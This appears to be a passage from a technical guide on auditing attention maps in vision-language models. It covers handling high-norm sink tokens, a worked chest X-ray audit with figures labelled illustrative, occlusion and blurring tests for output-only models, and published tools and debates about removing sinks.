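Deleting the flagged tokens and rescaling the rest of the map to 100% would suggest that the remaining patches account for everything the model took from the image. That may be false, because Luo and colleagues found that encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5 hold information about the main object. We know only that a sink's position doesn't indicate where its information came from.

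The auditor should instead leave the flagged tokens blank on the map and print their share of attention and contribution beside it, under a label such as "no reliable location". The colour scale should stay the same, so that a map covering a tenth of the contribution doesn't look as strong as one covering nine-tenths. The auditor should report these shares for each map, because they can vary greatly from image to image, as Lappe and Giese found for the attention of [CLS] in the largest DINOv2.

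The report should also include the raw map, the positions of the flagged tokens and the rule used to flag them, because another auditor might choose a different threshold.

If the non-local part contributes a lot, the auditor can try to trace it by hiding a region of the picture and measuring how much the flagged tokens' contribution changes. This shows whether that region supplied some of their content. Outliers can move when the picture changes, so the auditor has to compare the contribution of the whole group rather than that of the token at one position.

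### A worked audit

Take the earlier example of a chest X-ray with a hospital's label in the corner. A model with a 24 × 24 grid says there is fluid around the lungs, and its attention map is brightest beside the label. *All the numbers in this example are illustrative.*

Without the X-ray, the model gives the same answer to only 58% of 200 test questions, so it uses the images. The brightest token, in row 2 and column 22, receives 27% of the attention on the image, about 156 times an equal share.

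At the layer that the connector reads, 572 tokens have norms between 20 and 58, and four have norms between 108 and 135. A cutoff of 80 flags those four as encoder sinks, but the bright token isn't among them. Inside the language model, however, the bright token and one other have keys with a centred similarity above 0.9 to the text sink's key. Both stay bright when the auditor asks what kind of picture this is and whether the patient is standing. In the second shifted crop, the content from row 2, column 22 is at row 1, column 21, but the bright token is at row 1, column 9, twelve patches away.

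| Group | Tokens | Share of attention on the image | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder sinks | 4 | 8% | 6% |
| Language-model sinks | 2 | 41% | 3% |
| Label | 6 | 3% | 4% |
| Lungs | 150 | 28% | 62% |
| Everything else | 414 | 20% | 25% |

The auditor draws a map weighted by contribution, and its brightest area is the base of the left lung. A key edit gives a similar map. The edited model gives the same answer as before on 198 of the 200 questions, and two unedited runs agree on 199.

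The auditor next alters the image itself. With the original image, the model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 2.4. Blurring the label reduces this margin to 2.3, and blurring the base of the left lung reduces it to 0.3. Blurring each of 20 other regions of the same size as the lung base leaves a margin of 2.1 on average and never less than 1.6. Painting the regions grey instead of blurring them gives the same pattern.

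The auditor can now report that the answer depends mainly on the base of the left lung and shows no sign of depending on the label. Six tokens with no reliable location account for 49% of the attention on the image but 9% of the contribution. If blurring the label had reduced the margin to 0.4, the auditor would have had to report that the model relied on the label, whatever the corrected map showed.

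### When only the outputs are available

Many commercial models accept an image and return text without exposing attention or norms. An auditor can't find high-norm tokens in such a model, but can still rerun questions without the image or with regions of it hidden. These tests can also check a map that the provider supplies.

If the model returns probabilities, the auditor can measure the margin, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did with CheXagent, an X-ray model that doesn't expose the attention they needed. They compared hiding the region the radiologist had boxed with hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the boxed region lowered the margin more than hiding the random one, by 0.57 with grey paint and 0.69 with blur. On another there was no clear difference (0.04), so testing on a single dataset would have given the wrong impression of the model. If the model returns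 only text, the auditor can ask each question several times and count how often the answer changes.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Hiding each patch of a 24 × 24 grid in turn takes 576 model runs per question, though dividing the image into 64 larger blocks reduces this to 64. *GLIMPSE* (2025) calls such methods impractical for long answers, because the number of runs grows with the size of the image and the length of the text.

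Hiding whole objects takes less computation. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a method that divides the picture into objects and estimates each one's Shapley value, the average change in the output from adding that object to different selections of the others. It takes less than a minute per image. The method can score only the objects it finds, so it might miss a faint watermark.

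Hiding random parts of the picture can fail altogether to show which parts matter to the model's output. RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, gave nearly uniform maps for MedGemma because the masks hardly changed the model's output.

An auditor can use a model's explanation of its answer to choose which image regions to test. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked models to explain their answers, then used an image generator to alter the visual details the explanations mentioned. If the answer and explanation stay the same after the edit, the detail probably wasn't a real reason for the answer. They found substantial gaps in faithfulness in several models over 120 examples. The procedure also produces records intended for regulators.

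### Tools, and the case against cleaning

Published tools cover parts of this procedure. Sadanandan and Behzadan have released code for their protocol, which includes the control regions and the occlusion test but no step for finding sinks. *Prisma* (2025) is an open toolkit for studying the internals of vision transformers and could serve as a base for the norm plots. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) describes VLM-Lens, a tool for probing vision-language models. VLM-Lens doesn't directly support interpreting attention, and the way it stores data rules out gradient methods such as Grad-CAM.

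Some researchers think removing sinks does harm. Yoo and colleagues argue that sinks supply a direction that organises all the other tokens. When they removed attention heads that attended strongly to sinks, one at a time, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for one head and fell by 3.9 for another, though both had similar sink scores. They recommend strengthening the sinks' influence, which slightly improved their models.

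*Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) argues that language-model sinks must be kept because they stabilise the softmax, while encoder sinks should be removed because they crowd out useful tokens. The first claim fits the text sink, but Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens that act as language-model sinks in LLaVA-1.5 and found no measurable harm. The second claim is about which tokens to keep when there isn't room for all of them. An auditor doesn't have that limit, and so has less reason to discard tokens that may hold information about the image.

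These objections apply to changing the model, not to hiding tokens in the picture or weighting them by contribution. A cleaned map can still mislead, as the largest DINOv2 with registers shows, and the reader can no longer see the stray bright spots that would signal a problem. That is another reason to print the raw map next to it.
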